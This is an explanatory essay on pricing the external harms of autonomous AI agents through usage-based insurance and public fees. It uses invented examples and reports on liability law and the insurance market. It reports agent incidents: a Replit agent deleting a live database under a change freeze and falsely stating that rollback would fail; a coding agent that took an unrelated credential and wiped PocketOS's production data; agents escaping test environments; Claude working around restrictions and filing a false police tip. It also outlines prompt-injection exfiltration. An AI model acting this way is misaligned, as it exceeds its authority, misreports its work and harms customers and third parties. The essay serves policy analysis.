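# Usage-based risk pricing for harms caused by autonomous AI agents

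## Why deployers of AI agents may not pay for the harm they cause

Under usage-based risk pricing, people pay more the more they engage in an activity that may harm others, and the more dangerously they do it. Car insurance priced by the mile is one example. Insurers and researchers now propose something similar for AI agents, which are AI systems that plan and take actions with little or no human approval of each step. The charge could be an insurance premium or a public fee, and it could rise with the amount of text an agent processes, the actions it takes, the jobs it finishes, or the freedom it has to act alone. The aim is to make the party that causes a harm bear its cost, which economists call internalising the harm.

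A deployer is the firm or person that puts an agent to work. Deployers rarely make the underlying AI model, which usually comes from a model provider such as Anthropic or OpenAI. Another company may sell the finished agent.

### What an agent does that a chatbot does not

A chatbot produces text for a person to read. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as AI that turns a general instruction into a plan and carries it out, by placing orders, moving funds or changing software. The paper gives examples of failures by both. Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy, and a ruling made the airline honour it, but the mistake could cost money only once somebody relied on it. A coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live database, which caused a loss without anyone having to act on the mistake.

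In July 2025, Replit's agent deleted records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies from a project that was under a freeze on all changes, Fortune (2025) reported. Jason Lemkin, who founded the software community SaaStr, was trying out the agent on the project. The agent's messages wrongly stated that a rollback would not work, and Lemkin recovered the data by hand. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced automatic separation of test and live databases, improvements to the rollback system, and a mode in which the agent can plan but not act.

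Nine months later an agent did something similar at PocketOS, a small company whose software runs bookings, payments and vehicle tracking for car rental firms. Its founder, Crane, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. On 24 April 2026 the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in a test environment when it hit a credential mismatch. The agent looked for another credential and found one in an unrelated file. It used that credential to delete a storage volume holding the live database at the hosting company Railway, with a single command that took nine seconds.

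Nobody had asked for the deletion, and in Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab attributes the problem to the loose connection between what people ask of an agent and what it does. A person who types a command knows the reason for it, but an agent works from an interpretation of the task, which can drift. People who notice a mistake tend to stop and ask for help, while agents, in Abdelwahab's experience, tend to keep going.

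### Whose loss it is

The loss in the Replit case fell on Lemkin, who had chosen to run the agent. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* describes a similar case, in which the professor also lost a year of lecture notes. Users who bear such losses themselves already have a reason to be more careful, so they do not need an extra charge. Lemkin told Fortune that, knowing what he now knew, he would have challenged the agent's report instead of relying on it.

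The PocketOS deletion also harmed rental firms, which had customers at the counter on the Saturday morning and no record of who they were. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. The *PocketOS* page of the AI Incident Database, a public register of AI failures, lists both PocketOS and the rental firms as disrupted. The rental firms' loss is external harm, meaning loss that falls on someone other than those who chose to run the agent and profit from it. Insurers make nearly the same distinction between first-party losses, which the policyholder suffers, and liability to outsiders.

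Estimates of the external harm depend on when they are made. Crane's post, written about thirty hours after the deletion, treats three months of reservations as lost. Railway later recovered all the data, so the remaining harm was a weekend of confusion and a lot of manual work. An estimate made that Saturday would have been far too high.

A customer's loss counts as external harm whenever the customer could not have taken the risk into account when judging the price. The rental firms are paying customers and can leave PocketOS, but this might be enough to discipline PocketOS only if they know how risky it is. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) shows why, using the example of restaurants and food poisoning. If diners know how risky each restaurant is, they add the risk to the price of the meal, and restaurants have to compete on hygiene even where the law doesn't make them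 pay for the harm. If diners know only the average risk, a restaurant that spends more on hygiene cannot charge more for its meals, and standards stay too low. Customers of companies that use agents seem much closer to the uninformed diners. Crane writes that the people at the end of the chain "had no idea any of it was possible".

Some victims have no contract with the deployer and are not quoted a price. In *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, Li, an actuary, imagines an agent that works for an insurance claims adjuster, misreads a shared inbox and sends a binding settlement offer to the wrong claimant. Li thinks there is little dispute that the agent is legally a tool and that its owner is responsible for what it does. But Li thinks it is still unclear how to price the exposure, because records of what agents did are limited and the same agent may behave differently the next time.

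A deployer that is liable in principle may still not pay. A customer who loses a small sum may never trace the loss to an agent, or may decide it is too small to be worth a claim. A small deployer may be judgment-proof, meaning that it can't afford the damages it could owe and so isn't deterred by them. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists this first among the distortions that push firms away from the right amount of care. And where the law requires only reasonable precautions, a firm that took them owes nothing for the accidents that happen anyway, even if every victim sues and the firm could afford to pay.

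### Expected harm, care and activity

Measuring the gap requires expected harm, which is the size of each possible loss times its probability, added up over all the losses. If loss *i* has probability *pᵢ* and size *Lᵢ*, expected harm is Σ *pᵢLᵢ*.

In a hypothetical example, a retailer runs a customer-service agent that handles a million tasks a year, such as tracing a parcel or refunding an order. The agent reads and writes tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models process and providers bill for. It also makes tool calls, which are requests to other software. In each task, one tool call changes a customer's record or moves money. Occasionally that call is wrong, and a customer loses $2,000.

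| The invented retailer's agent | Per task | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1 | 1,000,000 |
| Tokens | 20,000 | 20 billion |
| Tool calls | 10 | 10 million |
| Tool calls that change a customer's record or money | 1 | 1,000,000 |
| Incidents costing a customer $2,000 | 1 in 50,000 | 20 |
| Expected harm | $0.04 | $40,000 |

The retailer can bring the $40,000 down by making each task safer or by running fewer tasks. Shavell calls how carefully someone does something the care level, and how much of it they do the activity level. In the standard example, even careful drivers sometimes hit pedestrians. If the law excuses careful drivers, they will make even trips they barely value, because they don't have to account for the expected harm to pedestrians. Similarly, if taxi drivers who take due care owe nothing, their fares leave out the cost of the accidents that still happen, so passengers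 take too many rides. If the drivers must pay for every accident, careless or not (strict liability), fares rise by the expected loss per ride and demand falls.

Let *x* be what a deployer spends on care per task, *p(x)* the probability of harm, which falls as *x* rises, and *h* the size of the harm. Leaving ordinary running costs aside, a task costs society *x + p(x)h*. The best level of care, *x\**, minimizes that sum, and a task is worth running only if it brings in more than *x\* + p(x\*)h*. If the law excuses deployers who take reasonable care, a deployer spends *x\**, owes nothing more, and runs every task that brings in more than *x\**. The difference, *p(x\*)h*, is expected harm that nobody counts when deciding whether to run the task. If one task in 50,000 still causes a $2,000 harm after the retailer has taken reasonable care, the difference is four cents per task.

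Shavell assumes that the legal system costs nothing to operate. In practice, a four-cent charge has to cover the cost of collecting it, which is a serious constraint for an agent this safe.

### Why a flat premium leaves the next task free

Insurance shifts losses from the policyholder to the insurer, which pays the claims in return for a premium paid in advance. To set the premium, insurers start from the expected loss and add a loading for their costs, their profit and the capital they must hold. If the invented retailer were insured for all its customers' losses, its premium would be $40,000 a year before the loading.

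Suppose also that the premium is flat, and that halfway through the year the retailer considers having the agent recheck delivery addresses. Each check is an additional task, as risky as the others, and saves the retailer three cents. The retailer goes ahead because it keeps the savings and its premium stays the same. But each check adds four cents of expected harm, so half a million checks would add $20,000 to expected losses without raising that year's premium. If the insurer charged four cents per task, the retailer would drop the idea, which would be the right decision because each check adds more expected harm than it saves.

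Renewal partly corrects this. An insurer that sees thirty claims where it expected twenty will charge a higher premium the next year, and a deployer that looks ahead will take that into account. However, the correction comes late and may never reach the right firm. According to Trout and colleagues, insurers typically gauge exposure by a company's size or revenue. A firm that occasionally runs an internal tool for summarising documents is then rated the same as a firm of equal revenue with many customer-service agents, and the light user subsidises the heavy one. Annual renewal is also slow for a market growing this quickly. Trout and colleagues put the growth of business spending on the most advanced AI at over 300 per cent in 2025. They propose using telemetry, which is usage data that the provider's systems send to the insurer automatically, such as counts of tokens or of calls to the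 model.

Charging by use corrects only the activity level. Suppose the retailer could add a confirmation step that costs one cent per task and halves the incidents to one in 100,000. The retailer ought to add it, because it saves two cents of expected harm per task. But a fixed charge of four cents per task gives the retailer no reason to do so. The rate has to drop to two cents once the step is in place, so the insurer must find out whether the retailer has added it and whether it works. Trout notes that care is often harder for insurers to assess than activity, and therefore harder to encourage.

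Four more insurance terms matter for any such charge, and the same retailer can illustrate them.

A deductible is the part of each loss that the policyholder pays before cover begins. With a deductible of $500, the retailer would pay an expected $10,000 of the $40,000, or a cent per task, so a deductible already works as a small charge on use. With a deductible above $2,000, the insurer would pay nothing for these incidents. The policy limit is the most an insurer will pay, usually over a year. The policyholder is responsible for losses beyond the limit, and the victims bear whatever it cannot pay.

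Moral hazard is the reduced incentive to take care when someone else pays for the loss. If the retailer has full cover and a flat premium, it has no financial reason to buy the confirmation step, at least until renewal. According to Trout's analysis, the size of the problem depends mainly on the policy limit, because a higher limit shifts more of the loss away from the party in control.

Adverse selection is the tendency of high-risk customers to stay in an insurance pool priced at the average risk while low-risk ones leave. For example, two retailers might run the same number of agent tasks, one causing two cents of expected harm per task and the other six. At a common price of four cents per task, the lower-risk retailer pays double its expected harm and may well drop its cover. If it does, the insurer loses an average of two cents on every remaining task until it raises the price.

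### What a designer has to decide

The four-cent figure comes from invented numbers that a real insurer or regulator would not have. To set a charge for an actual agent, a designer must first find out which losses the deployer already pays for through the courts and existing insurance policies, because charging twice for the same loss would discourage useful work. The designer must then decide who collects the charge. An insurer could collect premiums and use them to pay victims, or a government could levy a Pigouvian tax, which is a tax per unit of activity equal to the external harm that one more unit causes.

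The collector needs a unit to charge for. The retailer's agent processes 20 billion tokens and changes a million records a year, and a charge per token would apply to different behaviour from a charge per change. Once the designer has chosen a token, an action, a task or a level of autonomy as the unit, they must estimate the expected harm per unit, probably from very few claims.

Estimating risk one customer at a time leaves out failures that deployers share, such as a faulty model update that hits thousands of them on the same day, so these failures need a separate provision. Insured deployers must also still have reasons to be careful. Finally, someone has to check whether deployers respond to the charge by dropping tasks that are not worth the risk or by making the remaining ones safer. If they do neither, the charge may compensate victims but will not have prevented any harm.

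## Finding out what deployers already pay for

A liability insurer pays what its policyholder legally owes to others. If a deployer owes nothing for a harm, or nobody can show that it does, the insurer pays nothing and has no reason to include the loss in the premium. Anyone designing a charge therefore needs to know how much of the expected harm deployers already pay for.

Suppose twenty customers a year each lose $2,000 to the invented retailer's agent, and eight of them notice, complain and get their money back. The retailer then pays $16,000 of the $40,000, or 1.6 cents per task, and customers bear the other 2.4 cents. An insurer that worked from past claims would set the premium at 1.6 cents before loading. At that premium, the retailer would reject the confirmation step that costs one cent per task and halves the incidents, because the step would save it only 0.8 cents in claims while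 preventing two cents of harm.

A regulator who overlooked the claims and added a fee of four cents would make the opposite mistake. The retailer would now pay 5.6 cents per task and would drop tasks that bring in five cents, even though they cause only four cents of harm.

### Who owes the victim

In the best-known ruling against a deployer, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay a customer about C$812, including interest and fees, after its chatbot invented a refund policy. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal rejected this and found that the airline had negligently misrepresented its policy. The customer did not have to pursue whoever built the chatbot. The ruling doesn't bind other courts, but Li describes the same principle for AI agents, citing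 the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin. They hold that because an AI agent lacks intentions, responsibility belongs to the person or company the agent acts for.

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. The rule applies to both developers and deployers and does not divide liability between them. It also creates no new duty to pay. Victims must still prove that the AI caused their loss, and defendants may still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that someone else shares the blame.

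Whether the developer or the deployer pays depends on the type of claim. Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024), in *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI*, describe four routes in American law:

- Negligence covers failures to take reasonable care.
- Products liability makes commercial sellers pay for injuries from defective products, however careful they were.
- A third doctrine imposes strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities.
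- Employers answer for wrongs their employees commit at work, and courts could plausibly extend this rule to AI agents.

Weil and colleagues expect developers and providers to bear most of the liability when a system is not capable enough for its job or pursues the wrong goal. In their view, users are liable for misuse and for relying on a system whose limits they knew or should have known.

Li places liability first on the agent's owner, so the two accounts differ on who would pay for an ordinary mistake by the retailer's agent. Courts may hold both responsible. Li describes *Mobley v. Workday*, in which a California court in July 2024 allowed a discrimination case over AI screening of job applicants to proceed on the theory that both the employer and the software company Workday could be directly liable. The court certified the case as a nationwide collective action in May 2025, but neither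 decision settled whether anyone had to pay.

Negligence is a poor fit for much of what agents do. Weil and colleagues define it as a duty to prevent foreseeable physical injuries, and a refund to the wrong account injures nobody physically. The retailer's customers can instead rely on their contracts with the retailer. The drivers at the rental counters after the PocketOS deletion had contracts with the rental firms, not PocketOS, so they would probably have had to complain to those firms.

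The European Union's new Product Liability Directive puts the cost on developers. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and it treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Manufacturers must compensate people harmed by a defective product, without proof of fault. A deployer that substantially modifies a system can count as its manufacturer. But only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, property damage, and loss of data that they don't use for work. The directive doesn't cover money that an agent sends to the wrong person, or the income a rental firm loses over a weekend.

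The AI Liability Directive, a second European law, proposed by the European Commission in 2022, would have made it easier to sue deployers. It would have let courts order firms to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a firm's fault had led to the system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, so these claims still depend on the ordinary law of each member state.

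The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the United States Congress, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties (Transformer, *The strongest AI bills yet*, December 2026). If Congress passed it, part of the cost of an agent's mistakes could move from deployers to developers, and a charge on deployers would have to fall by the same amount.

Munich Re warns in its *Frequently Asked Questions* on AI insurance that both developers and users could face claims, and that case law does not clearly establish which of them ends up liable.

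### What providers' contracts leave with the deployer

Contracts between firms then reallocate the liability that the law has assigned. OpenAI's and Anthropic's standard business terms from 2025 generally exclude indirect losses and cap each side's liability at roughly the previous twelve months' fees. The main exception is a promise to defend customers against certain claims, chiefly over intellectual property in the model's output. In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026), Leung, Zhang and colleagues found such promises in the terms of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google Cloud. They think the promises stay narrow because no provider will accept open-ended liability for everything its customers build.

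A cap tied to fees rises with usage, but it doesn't depend on what the agent can do. A firm that spends $500 a year on an agent with access to its payment system could recover about $500 from the provider, however much money the agent misdirects. The cap doesn't bind people outside the contract, who can still sue the provider where the law allows. But for most mistakes, a deployer that has compensated its customers cannot recover much of that money from the provider. This is a reason to start with the deployer when deciding whom to charge.

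### Cover under policies that never mention AI

Many deployers already have insurance that might pay for an agent's mistakes. An older policy that neither names nor excludes AI losses may still cover them, which is called silent cover. EMARKETER's *AI shopping agents create new liability questions for insurers* cites an estimate that more than 90 per cent of insurers' exposure to AI agents is under conventional policies. The estimate comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that sells cover for AI agents and so gains if buyers come to doubt their old policies. AIUC also employs Trout, the lead author of *Underwriting the Agent Economy*. A high share still seems likely, because policies that name AI are recent and few.

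Which policy pays depends on how the parties describe the loss. In Li's imagined cases, a loss falls under cyber insurance if an agent leaks its login details while calling another company's service. The settlement offer to the wrong claimant falls under errors and omissions insurance, which covers mistakes in professional work. A wrong refund by the retailer's agent would probably fall there too. Leung and colleagues point out that one event can fit several descriptions, because AI may be the cause of the loss, the tool, the product that failed, or just part of the background.

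Whether a cyber policy covers harm involving an AI agent can depend on how the policy defines its terms. Leung and colleagues ask whether a hidden instruction that hijacks an agent counts as unauthorised access to a computer system. The PocketOS agent raises a similar question because it used a working credential that nobody had given it for the job. *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (Rooprai and Saini, 2026) reports that the insurers MSIG, QBE and Beazley are reviewing their wording. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had recently disclosed that agents escaped from test environments and attacked other companies' systems without direct instruction, though no damage was reported. Insurers and their clients are now asking whether such an agent fits the usual definition of an attacker, and who is liable for what it does.

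Silent cover may compensate the victim, but as with any flat premium, the deployer pays nothing extra for running another task. Renewal does not reliably correct this. Trout and colleagues note that when AI losses are spread across many types of policy, insurers cannot tell which claims AI caused or which sectors are building up exposure. An insurer might notice a year of high losses without learning that agents caused them.

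In February, the reinsurance broker Lockton Re (2026) called for clearer classification of AI risks in a report with the AI insurance specialist Armilla. Snape (2026) reports in *AI agents are moving faster than human oversight* that the broker Lockton warned in November that autonomous transactions could change underwriting and pricing as human safeguards become less effective. Past claims come mostly from firms where a person approved each payment or contract, so they are a weak guide to claims at firms where an agent does.

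### The exclusions since late 2025

Some insurers have responded by excluding AI from older policies. The Insurance Services Office, part of the data company Verisk, writes standard policy forms that many American insurers use. Since January 2026 it has offered optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability policies. Trout and colleagues quote its definition of generative AI, which covers any machine-learning system that is trained on data and can create content or responses. They object that this groups agents with simpler systems that return text and wait for the next request.

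These clauses may change less than they seem to for an agent that handles money. General liability insurance pays mainly for bodily injury, damage to physical property, and certain other wrongs such as defamation. Even without them, it would rarely have covered a customer's $2,000 loss from a wrong refund.

Exclusions from professional cover matter more to the retailer. In late 2025, the insurer W. R. Berkley filed a form that excludes AI from policies for errors and omissions, for directors and officers, and for people who manage others' assets. Leung and colleagues count 39 of their 55 AI threats as excluded by this form. They count only three as excluded by the Verisk clauses, but they include only threats that the public wording directly captures, and they expect the clauses to exclude more in practice. AIG, Great American, Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance have also filed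 exclusions. According to Trout and colleagues, American regulators have approved over 80 per cent of such forms. A filing allows an insurer to add an exclusion but does not show how many policies contain it.

An exclusion can strengthen a deployer's incentive to use a safer agent. A solvent retailer without cover pays every successful claim itself, so each extra task adds to the claims it can expect to pay, and a safer agent saves it money immediately. If the retailer can't pay, its customers bear the loss. Trout and colleagues accept that exclusions correct a mispriced risk, but in their view, insurers that exclude AI risks leave the market and stop learning about AI losses. The head of AI insurance at Munich Re expects firms to buy back the missing cover, which would create demand for policies written for AI.

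### Policies that name AI risks

Several companies sell insurance that covers failures by AI agents. *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* (Goldman, 2025) describes how AIUC combines a safety standard, audits and liability insurance. Auditors try to make an agent leak data, invent facts or act dangerously, and the price is meant to reflect how safe the system is. Rune Kvist, AIUC's chief executive, compares this to cheaper car insurance for drivers whose cars have airbags and anti-lock brakes. Leung and colleagues list AIUC's cover at $50 million. In April 2025, Armilla launched a policy that covers AI model errors and failures by agents, and in January 2026 it raised the policy's limit to $25 million.

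The German reinsurer Munich Re has sold AI cover under the name aiSure since 2018. In one version, an AI vendor guarantees its customers a level of performance. If the system falls short, the vendor owes compensation and Munich Re covers the cost. Reinsurance News reports that claims depend on measured performance data, so they can be settled without a long investigation. Munich Re describes the cover as suited to frequent, low-severity errors, which would include the retailer's wrong refunds. A separate offering with the insurer Mosaic provides up to 15 million euros, US dollars or Canadian dollars in cover, according to Coverager's *Mosaic Insurance partners with Munich Re*.

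Unlike ordinary liability insurance, a performance guarantee can pay even when nobody is legally liable, but it pays the vendor's customer. Suppose the company that supplied the retailer's agent guaranteed no more than one wrong action in 50,000 tasks. If the agent exceeded that rate, the retailer would receive the compensation, and the people who had lost their refunds would get none of it unless the retailer passed it on.

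Other sellers include Testudo, which began underwriting AI liability in January 2026, and Munich Re's subsidiary HSB, which launched a policy for small businesses in March. Trout and colleagues put the highest current coverage limit at $50 million, which they consider one or two orders of magnitude too low for the largest deployments. They describe the policies as expensive, scarce and often narrow.

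Few policies appear to be priced by usage. Leung and colleagues catalogue 26 policies, add-ons and exclusions. They describe only aiSure as priced by volume, with a premium that rises with usage, and none as priced per action, conversation or token. Munich Re, which offers aiSure, states that a model's quality and the stability of its performance determine the premium. The two descriptions are compatible if quality sets the rate and volume sets how many units the vendor pays for, but neither gives the rate or the unit. Trout and colleagues recommend pricing by telemetry but do not describe it as current practice.

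### How much the new policies cover

Leung and colleagues compared 55 kinds of AI threat with the 26 items in their catalogue to find out which threats the market covers. For each of the 1,430 pairs, three people judged from public material whether the insurer claimed to cover the threat, excluded it, left it unclear, or took no position. Insurers took a position in 461 pairs. They claimed to cover the threat in 52.7 per cent of these, excluded it in 19.7 per cent and left it unclear in 27.5 per cent.

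The researchers call the first figure an upper bound because they counted a risk as covered if a product page named it, although the contract might contain exceptions. The percentages also count pairs, so a small policy with broad marketing can count for more than a large one with a narrow purpose. The result is consistent with AIUC's estimate that most exposure is in older policies, because a threat can appear in many new products that few firms have bought.

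The coverage insurers advertise also matches poorly with what goes wrong. Leung and colleagues cite their companion study, *Coverage Without Casualties?*, which compared the same threats with 3,054 publicly documented incidents from 2024 to 2026. Seven products covered model drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as real-world data changes, but the study found no recorded incident of it. Three covered deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent threat. Drift may well be more common than the count suggests, because public records miss many incidents and a slow decline in accuracy rarely makes the news. No seller of these policies has published claims data that could show how common it is.

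An agent is especially easy to exploit if it can see private data, read material from strangers and send messages out. The programmer Simon Willison calls this combination the lethal trifecta. An attacker can hide instructions in an email, and the agent may follow them and send the private data away. The retailer's agent would have all three features if it read customers' messages, looked up their orders and wrote back. Leung and colleagues found no product that clearly covers or excludes the combination itself, and none that appears to price it. They think deployers should first remove one of the three features, and insurers should ask about the design before offering cover.

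Leung and colleagues also found no product that covers the combined losses of many policyholders when one underlying model fails. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers exclude such failures for now.

### Losses that nobody claims

Some harm never reaches a court or an insurer. The customer in the Air Canada case needed a tribunal hearing to recover C$812, and someone with a smaller loss or less patience might not have pursued it. If an agent makes ten thousand people wait an extra twenty minutes, they lose more than 3,000 hours in total, but none of them has a claim worth bringing.

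Other losses leave no record. Li imagines two agents exchanging background information while working on a shared task, and one of them reveals who its owner's clients are. The clients may never find out. Even when people know something happened, the record may not explain it. Li reports that an agent built on the open-source project OpenClaw deleted the inbox of a director at Meta, and that another agent escalated a dispute with an insurance company, which then reopened an investigation. In both cases it was hard to reconstruct what the agent had done and why.

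Some harms have no price. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude had acted in unintended ways on real websites, some run by American government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Fortune reported that month that Claude Haiku 4.5 had submitted a false tip in July to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable.

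Anthropic judged the impact of these incidents to be minimal, which seems fair for the false tip, since nobody appears to have acted on it. The expected harm was larger, because an officer might have spent days on the tip or questioned an innocent person. Either is hard to put a dollar figure on, and the police department would have little reason to sue over the time it took to discard a message. Anthropic had built the model and was running it itself, yet two months passed before the police heard about the tip. An ordinary deployer with less access to the model's records would probably have had more trouble noticing the tip.

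Firms do sometimes respond to harm when nobody has made a claim. Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, although it reported no bill for damages. A less prominent company may have less reason to act because it has less of a reputation to protect. A public fee could in principle apply to harms that nobody claims for, because it does not depend on a victim coming forward.

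### A deployer that cannot pay

Liability also fails when the deployer has too little money to cover the damages, even if the victim has a perfect case. Take a second invented firm, a small shop with $100,000 in assets. Its agent has a 1 per cent chance each year of an error that costs other people $1 million in total, so the expected harm is $10,000 a year. But the shop can lose no more than it owns, so the shop's expected cost is 1 per cent of $100,000, or $1,000 a year. In general, if a harm of size *h* has probability *p* and the deployer has assets *A*, the deployer expects to pay *p* × min(*h*, *A*) and outsiders bear the rest.

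Suppose a safeguard that removes the risk costs $5,000 a year. It is worth buying overall because it prevents $10,000 of expected harm, but the shop won't buy it because it saves the shop only $1,000. The shop will also turn down insurance. Full cover would cost at least $10,000 a year and mostly protect other people from losses the shop could never have paid for. In a later paper, *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), Shavell found that parties who cannot pay for the harm they cause have too little reason to prevent it or insure against it.

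Compulsory insurance can correct both incentives. If the shop had to carry a $1 million policy, the insurer would charge at least $10,000 without the safeguard and very little with it, so the shop would spend the $5,000 on the safeguard. But the policy limit has to match the harm. With a compulsory limit of only $100,000, the premium before loading would be $1,000, and the shop would still skip the safeguard. After an accident, the policy and the shop's own assets would pay a total of $200,000, and the victims would bear the other $800,000.

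Weil and colleagues favour compulsory insurance for certain uses of AI and compare it to the insurance that drivers must carry. They warn that the largest AI accidents could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, more than even a very large company could pay. For the small shop, the more immediate obstacle is finding an insurer. If a government made cover compulsory today, small deployers would have to buy it in a market where specialist policies are scarce and expensive, and where several ordinary insurers have just filed forms to exclude AI.

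## Choosing between an insurance premium and a public fee

A government could charge the hypothetical small shop a fee equal to its agent's expected harm, $10,000 a year, instead of finding it an insurer. Shavell (2010) points out in *Corrective Taxation versus Liability* that an injurer can often pay a tax based on expected harm in full when it could not pay for the accident itself.

The shop will buy its $5,000 safeguard only if doing so lowers the fee. Somebody has to check that the safeguard is in place, and an insurer may be better at that than a tax office.

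### Deriving the charge

Suppose each task the hypothetical retailer could give its agent costs ten cents to run. The retailer will start with the most valuable tasks and keep adding more until the next one would bring in only ten cents. If *b(n)* is the total that *n* tasks bring in and *c* is the cost of running one more, the retailer stops where *b′(n) = c*.

Each task also causes an expected harm to customers, *e*, of four cents, ignoring for now anything the customers recover. The total net benefit to the retailer and its customers is highest where *b′(n) = c + e*, when the next task brings in 14 cents. Tasks that bring in between 10 and 14 cents earn the retailer a profit, but the profit is smaller than the expected harm. If the government charges *t* per task, the retailer stops where *b′(n) = c + t*, so setting *t = e* makes it stop at the best point. This is the Pigouvian tax, named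 after the economist Arthur Pigou, who set out the idea in 1920. The government does not need to know what any task is worth, because the retailer decides whether each task brings in enough to cover its cost and the tax.

The charge has to equal the harm from one more task, which can differ from the average harm per task. Suppose the retailer's staff catch fewer mistakes as the agent gets busier, so that total harm grows with the square of the number of tasks. At a million tasks, the total could still be $40,000, or four cents per task on average, but one more task would add eight cents. The correct tax would be eight cents per task, which would raise $80,000, twice the harm. An insurer that only had to cover its claims would collect $40,000 before adding expenses and profit. Its average price would be too low to discourage the least valuable tasks.

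### What the fee takes for granted

A flat fee per task matches the risk only if harm rises roughly in proportion to use. That is plausible for the retailer's wrong refunds, because each one comes from one task and costs one customer $2,000. It is much less plausible for failures like the PocketOS deletion, which depended on a credential that could wipe a live database. An agent that runs ten tasks a day with such a credential may be more dangerous than one that runs ten thousand without it.

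Deployers also differ in how much harm their agents cause. Shavell shows that the best rate for a tax that cannot distinguish between injurers is their average expected harm per unit. If two retailers' agents caused two cents and six cents of harm per task, for example, and the best single fee were therefore four cents, the safer retailer would give up tasks that would earn it three cents and cause two cents of harm. The riskier one would keep tasks that earn five cents and cause six. The safer retailer could not opt out of the fee as it might leave an insurance pool, but it would run too few tasks and the riskier one too many.

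The fee also needs a unit that the government can count. Model providers already count tokens and calls to bill for them, so a government could collect the fee through a fairly small number of companies. However, Faivre and Cen (2026) warn in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* that a tax on purchased AI encourages firms to build their own. A retailer that runs a freely downloadable model on its own machines receives no bill for tokens, so the tax office would have to rely on the retailer's own reports of its usage.

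Faivre and Cen also expect trouble over what counts as AI, since a firm could relabel a system or alter it slightly to escape a legal definition. One of their suggestions is to rely on a firm's own marketing, so a company that advertises an AI product would owe tax on all its data-centre use. That rule would at least discourage companies from describing ordinary software as AI.

The hardest requirement is that the regulator must know the expected harm. An outsider can't easily learn that the retailer's agent makes a costly mistake once in 50,000 tasks. The retailer may not know either, if most customers never complain. Courts have an easier job because, as Shavell stresses, they only have to measure the harm that happened, not work out how likely it was.

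Shavell conjectures that taxes work best for pollution of the air or large bodies of water, because a given amount of a pollutant does similar harm whoever releases it and victims struggle to prove where it came from. Liability works better for oil spills and crane accidents, where the risk varies widely between injurers and depends on their precautions. Consistent with this, Shavell (2011), in *Corrective Taxation versus Liability as a Solution*, finds that governments have used corrective taxes mainly for pollution and have left most other harms to liability.

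AI agents cause harms of both kinds. A deleted database is more like a crane accident, because the owner is identifiable, the loss is large and someone failed to take an obvious precaution. When an agent makes ten thousand people wait an extra twenty minutes, the harm is more like smoke, and a fee may be the only way to charge for it.

### Charging only for what liability misses

The fee has to change whenever a change in liability law affects how much customers recover. While the invented retailer's customers recover only $16,000 a year, the fee should cover the remaining 2.4 cents of harm per task. If a new rule made refunds easier to claim and customers recovered $25,000 in an average year, only $15,000 of harm would be left, so the fee should fall to 1.5 cents. If it stayed at 2.4 cents, the retailer would pay twice for $9,000 of harm.

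Shavell models injurers who choose both how much to do and how carefully to do it. In this model, the best combination keeps full liability and adds a tax for the harm that liability doesn't cover. If victims recover a share *p* of the expected harm *y*, the tax is *(1 − p)y*. Abolishing liability and charging the full four cents might seem simpler, but injurers would then take no precautions, because the tax depends only on the amount of activity. Liability gives them a reason to take some, because they pay less when they cause fewer accidents.

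The retailer's confirmation step illustrates the result. It costs one cent per task and halves the number of incidents. The table assumes that customers recover 62.5 per cent of their losses ($25,000 of $40,000) and that the retailer pays those claims itself.

| What the invented retailer faces | Cents per task without the step | Cents per task with the step | Does it add the step? |
|---|---|---|---|
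| Liability only | 2.50 | 2.25 | Yes |
| Four-cent fee, no liability | 4.00 | 5.00 | No |
| Liability and a four-cent fee | 6.50 | 6.25 | Yes |
| Liability and a 1.5-cent fee | 4.00 | 3.75 | Yes |
| Liability and a 0.75-cent fee | 3.25 | 3.00 | Yes |
| True cost, including all customers' losses | 4.00 | 3.00 | It should |

With liability in place, the retailer adds the step because it now saves 1.25 cents in claims, up from 0.8 cents. The step lowers expected harm to two cents per task, of which only 0.75 cents goes uncompensated. A fee of 1.5 cents is right at first, but the regulator should cut it to 0.75 cents once the retailer adds the step, so that the retailer pays exactly the true cost of each task.

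If the retailer insures its liability at a flat premium, it loses this incentive until renewal, and the fee will not make up for it.

### Who sets the rate and who gets the money

An insurer loses money on claims if it charges too little and loses customers to rivals if it charges too much. Officials who misjudge a public fee bear neither loss. They may not discover the mistake, because when a fee is for unclaimed losses, there are no claims to compare it with.

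But an insurer profits from accurate pricing only for losses that lead to claims. If it also charged for the retailer's other $15,000, a competitor that left out that charge would win the business. The government can therefore add a fee for the losses that the premium leaves out.

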